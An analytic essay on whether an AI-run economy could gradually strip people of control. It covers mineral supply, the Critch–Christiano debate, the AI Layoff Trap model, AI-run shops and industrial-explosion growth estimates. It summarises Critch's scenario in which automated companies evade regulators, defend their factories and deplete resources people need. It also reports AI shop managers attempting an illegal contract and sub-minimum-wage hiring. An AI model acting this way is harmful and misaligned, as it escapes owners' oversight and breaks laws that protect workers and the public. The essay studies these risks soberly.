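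| Size of economy | Additional copper needed (million tonnes) | Grade of the last ore mined | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne (today = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Today | 0 | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times larger | 800 | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 |
| 5 times larger | 3,200 | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 |
| 10 times larger | 7,200 | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 |

In an economy five times the size of today's, mining a tonne of copper would take about twice as much equipment as it does now, which would be expensive but not prohibitive. However, geologists have identified only about 2.1 billion tonnes of copper, so miners would have to find another billion tonnes or more.

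The figures for a tenfold economy aren't credible. Estimates of all extractable copper, including undiscovered deposits, come to 5 or 6 billion tonnes, less than the 7.2 billion such an economy would need. A grade of 0.15% is also below the roughly 0.2% at which crushing ore and floating off the copper minerals stops being practical. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that below about 0.1%, copper mostly stops forming its own minerals and its atoms are scattered inside ordinary rock. Getting them out means breaking down the rock chemically, which could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy, a jump that a smooth curve through past grades doesn't capture.

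The table could also be too pessimistic, because it doesn't account for improvements in mining technology or for seabed mining. Lumps of metal on the seabed in one part of the Pacific hold about 230 million tonnes of copper, equal to ten years of world production at the current rate. As of 2025 nobody had mined them commercially, because the international regulator had not finished its rules.

The table also assumes that a larger economy will use copper for everything today's economy does, but aluminum can often replace it. An aluminum cable needs a cross-section about 1.6 times as large to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines are already aluminum. Motors and transformers wound with aluminum are about 1.3 times as large. Replacing copper is harder inside a server, where space is tight, but switching power lines and transformers to aluminum leaves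 more copper for servers.

Aluminum makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so ore isn't the limit. Producing each tonne of metal takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. If data centers could replace the half a million tonnes of copper they use each year with 250,000 tonnes of aluminum, smelting the aluminum would take 3.75 terawatt-hours, less than 1% of the electricity that data centers used in 2025. Iron, the main ingredient of steel, is even less of a worry, because the poorest ores that miners use have about half the iron content of the best.

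### Refining and export controls

Chipmakers use gallium in some advanced circuits. The world produces less than a thousand tonnes a year, and data centers could account for more than a tenth of demand by 2030. Gallium isn't geologically scarce. Refineries can recover it as a by-product when they process aluminum ore, but most don't. Supply is vulnerable because China does 80–90% of the world's refining of gallium, silicon and rare earths, according to Van de Graaf. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, and from late 2024 it added curbs on tungsten, indium and several other metals. The prices of many of these metals jumped.

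Refineries outside China could extract more gallium, but building the equipment would take years. Their investors would also face the risk that China might later lift its restrictions and sell gallium too cheaply for the new plants to compete. Like memory makers, they might decide that today's high prices don't justify building. Governments can reduce the risk by guaranteeing a price, and chipmakers can stockpile gallium because they need so little of it.

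Known reserves of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, would last more than 200 years at the 2024 rate of production, but miners can't choose which of the metals they dig up. Magnets that have to work at high temperatures need dysprosium, which comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. To get a tonne of dysprosium, miners may have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of mixed rare earths, most of which they might not be able to sell. Data centers use rare earths in cooling fans, where a larger motor with weaker magnets may be acceptable, but manufacturers of electric cars are less able to make that substitution.

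Poorer ore gradually raises costs for everyone, whereas an export ban can cut off one country within weeks and leave its rivals supplied. A Chinese ban on gallium would hurt American chipmakers but not Chinese ones, so it might do more to change which companies lead in AI than to slow the whole industry. A war or blockade that shut TSMC's plants in Taiwan would do far more damage, because almost every leading AI developer depends on them and replacing them would take years, even if ASML could supply the lithography machines.

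## When companies let AI decide how resources are used

Companies could buy all the chips and electricity they want and still have people decide how to use them. The third premise is that companies will hand those decisions to AI, because those that do will outcompete those that don't. The theory explains well why a board might check its AI less often than it would like, but explains less convincingly why the board couldn't take control back later. In practice, AI has run a few small shops, but most lost money, and people kept the final say over some of the most important decisions.

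### The production web

Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* starts with software that analyzes a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. The managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, some in place of a chief executive, and those without it fall behind.

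Automated companies also make deals faster than people can, so they increasingly trade with one another. For example, an AI-run steel supplier might answer a builder's order in a second, while a supplier with a human sales team answers the next morning. An AI-run builder in a hurry will buy from the faster supplier even if its steel costs slightly more. In the story, automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities come to trade mostly among themselves. Manufacturers join them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. Together these companies form the production web, which can run without input from companies outside it.

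Most people gain at first. Goods become very cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because American competition law depends mostly on whether consumers are worse off. The companies also find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, leaving regulators few records they can follow. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone is sure, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies go on to deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until people can no longer survive.

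Each company in the 2021 story roughly tries to maximize production, but in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) each pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which its AI learned by imitating human business leaders. The later version is more believable, because AI systems do learn a great deal by imitation and could learn to seek expansion that no owner asked for. Critch and Russell also allow for an ending in which people manage to shut the web down, though doing so causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. They compare people in the story to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up having to protect the trees.

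The story is fiction, so each step needs its own support. The least supported step is the one from boards that don't understand their companies to boards that can't stop them. A board that doesn't understand its company can still freeze the company's accounts or cut off its power. In one version, governments could shut down the web of companies only by fighting a civil war against it and the people who depend on it. But Critch doesn't explain how the companies came to defend their factories so well while police and armies still answered to people.

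### An outcome that doesn't depend on who acts

Critch wrote several versions of the story to show that different actors could bring about the same ending. In one, the banks automate to keep up with their customers. Governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The fastest version begins with software agents that arrange deals for a commission. They have agreements with almost every major company by day 150, and within a year they are building mines and factories.

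Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it gets back on course after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on which people, companies or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

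If the economy works like this, making one company's AI safer or shutting it down will achieve little, because another company will take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies. But he chose how every version ends, so their shared ending isn't evidence about real economies. Companies that stop letting AI make these decisions would provide better evidence. If a supermarket chain stopped AI from ordering its stock and lost its customers to chains that allowed it, the process would have corrected for the chain's decision. If the chain kept its customers and other chains copied it, the process would not be robust.

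### Whether loyal AI would be enough

Paul Christiano, who two years earlier had published his own account of how people could gradually lose control, thought Critch had misidentified the cause. In the comments on Critch's post, he argued that a company with an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what the owners want, would also automate fully, join the same trading network and invest as hard as its rivals. It would then spend the proceeds on its owners. In his view, competition explains why companies produce and reinvest so much, but not why their owners would never benefit. If food became desperately short, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure food as it had to build factories. It would also warn the board if it saw disaster coming.

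Christiano thought that looking after people would slow a company's growth very little. Suppose one owner reinvests 95% of their returns and spends the rest, while everyone else reinvests 99%. He estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by only about 31%, and the owner's wealth still grows about 6,900-fold. The result depends heavily on how much the owner spends. An owner who reinvests only 50% ends up 105 times as rich, but with about 1% of their original share.

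Critch replied with an account in which no AI disobeys anyone. A company's board and its automated chief executive meet often at first, and the board corrects the AI's decisions. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meeting. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Every board would prefer that all boards kept meeting with their AIs, but they fail to agree to do so, partly because competition law limits agreements between rivals.

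Christiano answered that an AI is not aligned if its owners must keep checking it to stop it from drifting away from what they want. He called this a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. He and Critch therefore disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so an AI can satisfy its board today and still be slightly misaligned. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is practically zero). The comparison only works if small errors compound, and they may not if the board or the AI corrects them along the way.

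Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. The United States, its main allies and China, which together produced about two fifths of the world's output at the time, were few enough to bargain with one another. They also already regulated companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were loyal, they would warn them of the danger. Critch was less confident and gave at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures would erode their control over technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single AI taking over the world at about 3% at most.

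Christiano has the better argument about what happens to companies' owners. Critch suggested that the parts of rival economies devoted to production would cooperate with one another and overwhelm the societies around them. Christiano asked why, for instance, American manufacturers would share their methods with Chinese rivals instead of profiting from them. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies loyal to their owners could make the same bargain, so this doesn't explain why the owners would lose out.

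Christiano's argument is less reassuring for people who own no shares. Another commenter noted that even shareholders can end up worse off when their shares rise, for example if the company pollutes where they live. People without shares have even less protection. Critch's account of the boards is also plausible, because it has the same structure as the two-company spending example. Each board may do better by dropping its checks whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither did.

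Companies' experience with AI could show whether Critch or Christiano is right. If companies had an affordable way to keep their AI acting in their interests but abandoned it because their rivals had, that would support Critch, and the remedy would be some kind of agreement or law. If companies spent heavily on checks and their AI still gradually stopped acting in their interests, the problem would be mainly technical, as Christiano believes. The best outcome would be AI that kept serving its owners well through years of light supervision, in which case dropping the meetings would do the owners little harm.

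### What checking costs

The pressure on Critch's boards depends on how much growth they give up by checking their AI's decisions. If a company that checks grows 10% a year and an otherwise identical rival grows 12%, after 30 years the company is 58% as large as the rival. That loss is real but slow, which leaves decades to find checks that slow growth less or to pass a law. If checking cuts the company's growth to 6%, it ends up only 19% as large.

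Even a small delay can be ruinous when the fastest bidder takes the whole contract. Companies should therefore feel the most pressure to delegate decisions to AI in businesses such as share trading, where a fraction of a second matters. They should feel much less pressure when deciding where to build a power plant or a data center, because a board that takes an extra week to approve a five-year project delays it by about 0.4%. This is a problem for the argument that company growth could drive the supply of resources to advanced AI, because the slow decisions commit the most land, energy and materials.

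Checking could also become harder as AI improves. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research that found that motivating people to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable. If an AI gets one in a hundred purchases wrong, an employee who reviews 200 a day will find about two mistakes a day. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, the employee will find one about every ten working weeks and will probably stop looking carefully long before then. Ending the reviews would save the company money, but it might then miss a mistaken purchase large enough to bankrupt it.

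Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's work to be too fast, large and complicated for people to oversee closely. But boards don't follow every decision their employees make either. They set budgets, audit a sample of transactions and dismiss managers who perform badly. They could do the same with AI, and an AI system can log every order it places, which few human managers do. These methods catch frequent mistakes better than rare ones, and they don't help much if the board can't judge the overall strategy.

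### Losing the people who could take over

Kulveit and colleagues list other reasons companies may prefer AI to people. It takes years to train a human expert, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing it uses. Employers must follow minimum wage and workplace safety rules and pay social security contributions, but few equivalent rules or costs apply to AI. Investors will tend to put their money into companies that can expand without waiting for staff.

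Anticipatory disinvestment is the mechanism that would do most to make delegation permanent. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, companies stop training staff for it and students stop studying it. This can happen years before AI is good enough to do the work, and the shortage of skilled people then becomes another reason to use AI.

Suppose a company has 100 experienced buyers, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and it hires no trainees because it expects AI to do the job. After seven years, about 48 are left. The board can order a return to human purchasing at any time, but if a new buyer needs five years to become good at the work, rebuilding the team will take at least that long. This can happen even if the AI is loyal and easy to understand.

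Companies and governments can preserve human skills if they are willing to pay for them. Airline pilots still learn to fly by hand, although autopilots do much of the flying, because regulators and airlines want someone who can take over. A company could likewise have its buyers handle a tenth of its orders themselves. That costs money every year but helps only in an emergency, so a company under competitive pressure is likely to cut it.

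### The AI Layoff Trap

Critch's boards don't slow down, even though they can see that they would all be better off if they did. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show mathematically how this could happen when companies replace workers with AI. A company that lays people off keeps all the savings, but those people then buy less, and most of the lost sales are at other companies.

In the model, identical companies sell to the same customers. Each company chooses once, at the same time as the others, what fraction α of its jobs to automate. An automated job saves *s*, the difference between the worker's wage and the cost of the AI. Jobs get harder to automate as a company automates more of them, so the next job costs *k*α to convert. Workers spend part of their income on the companies' products, while owners spend nothing on them. Laid-off workers replace only part of their lost wages, so each automated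 job reduces the companies' combined sales by ℓ.

With *N* companies, each one bears only ℓ/*N* of the sales lost through its own layoffs. It therefore automates until

α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

while the companies together would earn most at

α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

The first is larger whenever there is more than one company, unless automation is so profitable that both formulas result in automating every job, or so unprofitable that both result in automating none. The gap grows with the number of companies. A monopolist wouldn't automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss in sales.

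Suppose there are seven companies with 100 workers each. A worker earns $100,000, and AI does the same job for $30,000, so *s* is $70,000. Workers spend half their income on the companies' products, and those laid off replace 30% of their wages, so ℓ is $35,000, of which each company bears $5,000. If *k* is $100,000, each company automates 65 jobs, although automating 35 each would be best for all of them. The table shows how a company's yearly profit changes compared with when no company automates.

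| Jobs automated by the company | Jobs automated by each rival | Saved on wages | Cost of converting jobs | Lost sales | Change in profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 35 | 35 | $2.45m | $0.61m | $1.23m | +$0.61m |
| 65 | 35 | $4.55m | $2.11m | $1.38m | +$1.06m |
| 35 | 65 | $2.45m | $0.61m | $2.13m | −$0.29m |
| 65 | 65 | $4.55m | $2.11m | $2.28m | +$0.16m |

Each company earns more with 65 layoffs whatever its rivals do, so all seven choose 65. Each then gains $0.16 million, compared with $0.61 million if they had cooperated, and together they lay off 210 more people. Knowing this in advance doesn't help them, and neither does a promise to hold back, because each would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated job can correct the problem. In this example the tax would be $30,000, the total sales that the other six companies lose from each layoff.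 A tax on profits wouldn't change anyone's choice, because the number of layoffs that gives the highest profit before the tax also gives the highest profit after it.

The trap can disappear for owners when AI becomes very good. If converting jobs cost nothing in the example, each automated job would save $70,000 and reduce the group's sales by only $35,000. Owners would earn most by automating everything, and only the workers would lose. When AI is nearly free, lost sales can't exceed the savings, because workers can't spend more than their wages. Advanced AI might therefore leave owners with no common interest in slowing down. However, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the gap widens when AI also lets companies produce more, because each company automates to win customers from the others and the gains cancel out.

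The result also depends on how quickly people find new work. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, each layoff would increase sales, and companies would automate too little. Assuming that owners spend nothing is convenient for one industry but unrealistic for a whole economy, where profits pay for something, even if only more data centers. The fourth premise concerns whether such spending could replace human customers.

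The model is indirect evidence for the third premise. It explains why companies might automate faster than they would like, but it concerns who does the work rather than who makes the decisions. Each company in the example still employs 35 people, who could decide how to spend the money.

### Shops run by AI

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, tested delegation by having an AI run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets and a tablet for payment. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they named Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and decided when to restock. Employees could message it with requests, and people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

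Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but it lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. An employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who were almost all of its customers. Claudius then announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

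The second phase used newer models and better tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding an AI chief executive helped less. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two AIs ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, a problem that could affect any company that plans to have one AI supervise another.

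People still had to intervene in some of the business's decisions. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. It never had access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters testing an AI-run vending machine in their newsroom persuaded it to give away its whole stock.

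Andon Labs moved on to real shops within a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). In April 2026 it opened Andon Market in San Francisco to see how AI performs when it is responsible for a whole business, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) reports that the AI manager, Luna, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers, and describes the company's shops as having no human decision-makers. Luna told Sherwood News that it handled hiring, purchasing and pricing, and that advisers at Andon Labs helped with certain things.

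The people at Andon Labs had a direct role when Luna decided in August to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Luna had repeatedly warned the worker and recommended the dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). When a journalist visited in September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot.

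A café in Stockholm has done no better. In April, Andon Labs gave its AI manager, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor tables and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the money went on setting up the café, but Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thinks Mona lost track of earlier orders once they no longer fit into the limited amount of text it can process at once. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days,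 and that on many days the AI cost as much to run as the café took in.

These results are weak evidence of what AI could do in a few years. Project Vend improved considerably within months, and many human-run cafés fail too. Even after the first, unprofitable phase, Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon, because AI only has to match human performance at a lower cost in some cases. But the shops don't yet show that competition forces companies to delegate decisions to AI. Andon Labs lets AI run them as an experiment and can afford to lose the money, and no rival café has had to replace its manager to keep up with Mona.

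The shops also pass the test of whether people can take control back. During a vote on a name for the planned AI chief executive, Claudius got confused and announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment took control back and gave it to the AI they had already chosen. This was easy because the business was tiny and nobody depended on it.

### Where machines already decide

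Adoption surveys can't show how much decision-making larger companies have delegated to AI. Yu and colleagues, for example, count the S&P 500 companies that have built AI deeply into their business, but not how many of the AI's decisions people still check. Kulveit and colleagues think companies have handed over only a small part of their choices so far, mainly in trading, logistics and product recommendations. Much of the software used in those areas is far simpler than today's AI models.

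Share trading is the clearest case of companies giving up human approval because it was too slow. An early failure was the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, according to Critch and Russell. No single company had planned the crash, and people were able to reverse the damage afterward.

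The trading firms kept their programs. A firm that went back to human approval on its own would have lost business to faster rivals, as Critch would predict. But US regulators had the exchanges adopt rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. The pause applies to every firm at once, so none of them loses business to rivals by stopping.

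## Could machine-run industry expand itself?

The fourth premise is that the industry supplying AI can keep expanding with little human labor and little human demand. Data on American factories suggest that an industry without human workers could double every year or two. But this growth would require machines that can do nearly every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, and today's robots can do few of them. A shortage of customers is a smaller problem than it looks, because a few rich buyers could replace many ordinary ones.

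### From AI supervisors to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages in which AI could speed up physical production.

In the first stage, people do the manual work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras so that AI can advise each of them and plan the work of the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, companies would become three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as office staff replaced by AI moved into these jobs. As evidence for the productivity gains, they note that the best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the top companies are about three times as productive as the average company.

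A tenfold increase is probably too high an estimate. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, is more cautious in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles on how fast an automated economy could grow. He cites US statistics in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than an average plant. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could improve, such as management. If companies gained a third of that 50% instead of tripling their productivity, the total increase would be less than fivefold.

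In the second stage, robots and other machines take over the manual work, including making more robots. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, rather than any single robot copying itself.

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how quickly the number of robots could double with today's technology and plentiful AI to run it. The first is based on US manufacturers, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. At that rate, they could produce the equivalent of their own capital in about two years. Working day and night under better management might cut this to a year or less. The second is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. A $100,000 robot that did the work of six laborers, each paid $40,000 a year, would take five months. Rushing to build new factories for the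 robots would lengthen this to one or two years, and replacing human engineers and managers with AI would shorten it to about a year.

Both estimates leave something out. Manufacturers' $5.4 trillion of capital doesn't include the mines and power plants that supply them. A laborer's wage is also a poor guide to how much money a robot would bring in once millions of robots were available for the same work. So far robots have multiplied much more slowly, with the latest doubling of the world's total taking six years. But solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times of high demand.

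In the third stage, very small machines build larger things, perhaps by placing individual atoms. The evidence comes mostly from biology. Some bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that matter can copy itself quickly, but none of these organisms makes power lines or computer chips, and nobody has designed a tiny machine that can. The fourth premise doesn't depend on this stage, since robot factories that doubled every few years would be enough.

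### The von Neumann growth rate

A better estimate of how fast robot factories could grow has to include everything they depend on. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This rate is now called the von Neumann growth rate.

The simplest case is an economy with one good, a machine that makes more machines. Suppose each machine makes 0.9 machines a year and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. If *K* is the number of machines, then

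d*K*/d*t* = 0.9*K* − 0.1*K* = 0.8*K*

and *K* grows in proportion to e^(0.8*t*). It doubles after (ln 2)/0.8 = 0.87 years, or about 10 months. If the owners reinvest only half of the net output and consume the rest, the growth rate is 0.4 a year and doubling takes about 21 months.

To grow as fast as it can, an economy with several goods also has to make them in the right proportions. Suppose it has 300 machines, of which 30 wear out each year. In a steel mill, a machine makes two tonnes of steel a year. In a machine factory, a machine turns one tonne of steel into one new machine a year. With 100 machines in mills and 200 in factories, the mills make exactly the steel that the factories need, and the economy builds 200 new machines and grows by 57%. With only 50 machines in mills, the factories get enough steel for 100 new machines, and the economy grows by 23%. With 150 in mills, half the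 steel goes unused and the economy grows by 40%. The von Neumann rate is the growth rate with the best mix, which here is 57% a year.

### The calculation for 400 sectors

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models a US economy in which robots and computing replace all human workers. The model uses government tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and companion figures on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. Binder adds one sector for robots and another for computing, then finds the mix of sectors that grows fastest.

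In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000. At $30 an hour it could do about $260,000 of work a year, so it would earn back its price in six weeks. The AI that controls it runs in a data center, where a server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and power equipment. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, one server can do the thinking of about 130 workers, partly because people work only about 2,000 hours a year.

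At these prices, robots and computing barely slow the economy's growth. Even if both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in about two years with plants running their current hours. But a tenfold increase may be too mild a test, because estimates of the computing needed to match a brain span a factor of 10,000. If the true figure were 100 times the central estimate, a server would replace only 1.3 workers, and the computing to replace each worker would cost over $300,000.

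The table shows how many months the economy takes to double as Binder adds each cost to those above it. He expects robot-run plants to fall between the last two columns.

| Costs included | Plants run their current hours | Plants run around the clock, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labor is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing replace labor | 15 | 11 | 7 |
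| Mining and energy need more capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The economy therefore doubles in about 9 to 14 months if all output is reinvested, or in about 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consume some of it. The mining and energy row allows for poorer ores and for replacing fossil fuels. Oil would run short first, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. If plants ran around the clock and got all their power from solar panels with four-hour batteries, robots and computing would double the economy in 18 months instead of 11, not counting delays and consumption.

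Construction delays matter because the economy keeps growing while a factory is unfinished. In the one-good example, suppose a machine starts work *T* years after its parts are made. The machines starting work today then come from the output of an economy that was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate, so

*g* = 0.9e^(−*gT*) − 0.1.

A two-year delay raises the doubling time from 10 months to 24. Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. If each machine made 1.8 machines a year instead of 0.9, the doubling time would fall to 5 months without the delay, but only to 16 months with it. Binder's table assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, which is about right if they take a year to complete, because their materials arrive throughout construction.

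This is better evidence than comparing robots with rats, because it uses the inputs of existing factories. The method has also worked before. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, recounts that in 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief used such tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief was forecasting an economy with human workers and ordinary growth. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder says that people who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

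### The first doubling takes longest

Even once robots were ready, the US economy couldn't immediately start doubling every year, because it makes the wrong mix of goods. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, construction from 5% to 20%, and basic metals from less than 1% to 7%. Reaching that mix would first take years of investment in steelworks and machine-tool plants.

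Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. It grows slowly because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Meanwhile, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive, and more people might work in factories. The boom would therefore use more human labor at first, and the fourth premise could come true only later.

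These estimates assume a planner who puts investment where it does the most good. Real companies build too much of one thing and too little of another, as memory makers have done for decades, so the first doubling could easily take longer than four years.

Growth might also be faster than Part 1 suggests, because Part 1 assumes production methods designed for human workers. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes offices, personnel departments and other things that only human workers need. It also allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, which makes sense when the economy will soon be several times larger. If robot labor were cheap, some old methods would also become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed more workers but less machinery per ton of steel. With all these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months. He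 is most confident about removing the offices, and much less sure how flimsy a machine can be before it stops being useful.

### Why holding back is hard

If an economy could grow this fast, its owners would be under pressure to reinvest. Binder gives the example of two countries of equal size whose economies can each grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. The first has twice the output of the second after about 21 months and more than seven times as much after five years. If the first spends that output on weapons, the second is in danger, so both have a reason to reinvest everything. Companies competing for market share face similar pressure.

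The pressure is weaker on a country that consumes less than half of its net output. If it consumed a tenth of it, it would grow at 0.72 a year and take almost nine years to fall to half its rival's size. By then its economy would have grown about 500-fold, if resources allowed, and a tenth of its output would be far more than its people consume today. This fits Christiano's argument that looking after people would slow growth very little. Even under competition, there would be enough for people to live well if whoever controls the output wants them to.

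### Who would buy the output

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, doubts that an economy could expand without ordinary consumers. Its 2023 paper *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* argues that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse. The owners would be left with investments like China's empty "ghost cities".

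In an economy that reinvests everything, companies sell only to other companies. A steel mill sells steel to a machine factory, which sells machines back to the mill. Sales can keep up with output as long as owners want to expand, but the mill will lose most of its orders when its customers stop expanding. If nobody ever wants the output for anything except further expansion, investors are relying on one another's confidence, much like buyers in a bubble.

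Supplying households could be a reason to expand machine-run industry for some years. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, so it would grow tenfold in about five and a half years. People would want the goods, but those who had lost their wages to machines might not be able to afford them, which is the problem "The AI Layoff Trap" describes.

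Governments could buy weapons for much longer, because each side in an arms race wants more whenever the other side gets more. Rich owners could pay for enormous projects such as space colonies, and AI systems that controlled companies might order equipment for goals of their own. None of these buyers needs the public to have any money, so a machine-run industry could do without mass consumers, though it would still need someone who wanted what it made.

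### Whether chip production could keep up

Even with willing buyers, the supply of chips could limit the growth of everything else. In the fastest-growing mix, data centers make up only about 0.5% of output, so the rest of the economy could afford to pay far more for computing. But paying more doesn't always speed up production, as the memory shortage shows, and chip factories take a long time to become productive after the buildings are finished.

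Binder's calculation could easily miss such a bottleneck. The tables it uses date from 2017 and group lithography machines with many other kinds of machinery. The calculation also treats the United States as if it made everything it uses, although the country depends on a single Dutch company for the machines that make the most advanced chips.

The number of chips required depends mainly on how much computing it takes to replace a person. At one server for every 130 workers, replacing the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States would take about 10 million AI chips, and Nvidia already sells millions a year. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, the total would be about a billion chips. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, sales of computing power would take about five years to rise a hundredfold. A shortage of chips could therefore delay an industrial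 explosion by several years, but it would prevent one only if chip production stopped growing.

### Whether robots are good enough

Some robot bodies are already fairly cheap. In August 2026 Binder wrote that the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and that Tesla was reportedly aiming to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Most full-size humanoids still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies make few of them and engineer each one individually. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, as of 2025, fewer than 100,000 humanoids had ever been made.

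A robot's price matters less than its skill. Binder calculates that even a $300,000 robot would pay for itself in 14 months if it could work around the clock as well as a person. No robot on sale can do that. The most advanced ones can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are much simpler tasks than repairing a furnace or wiring a power station.

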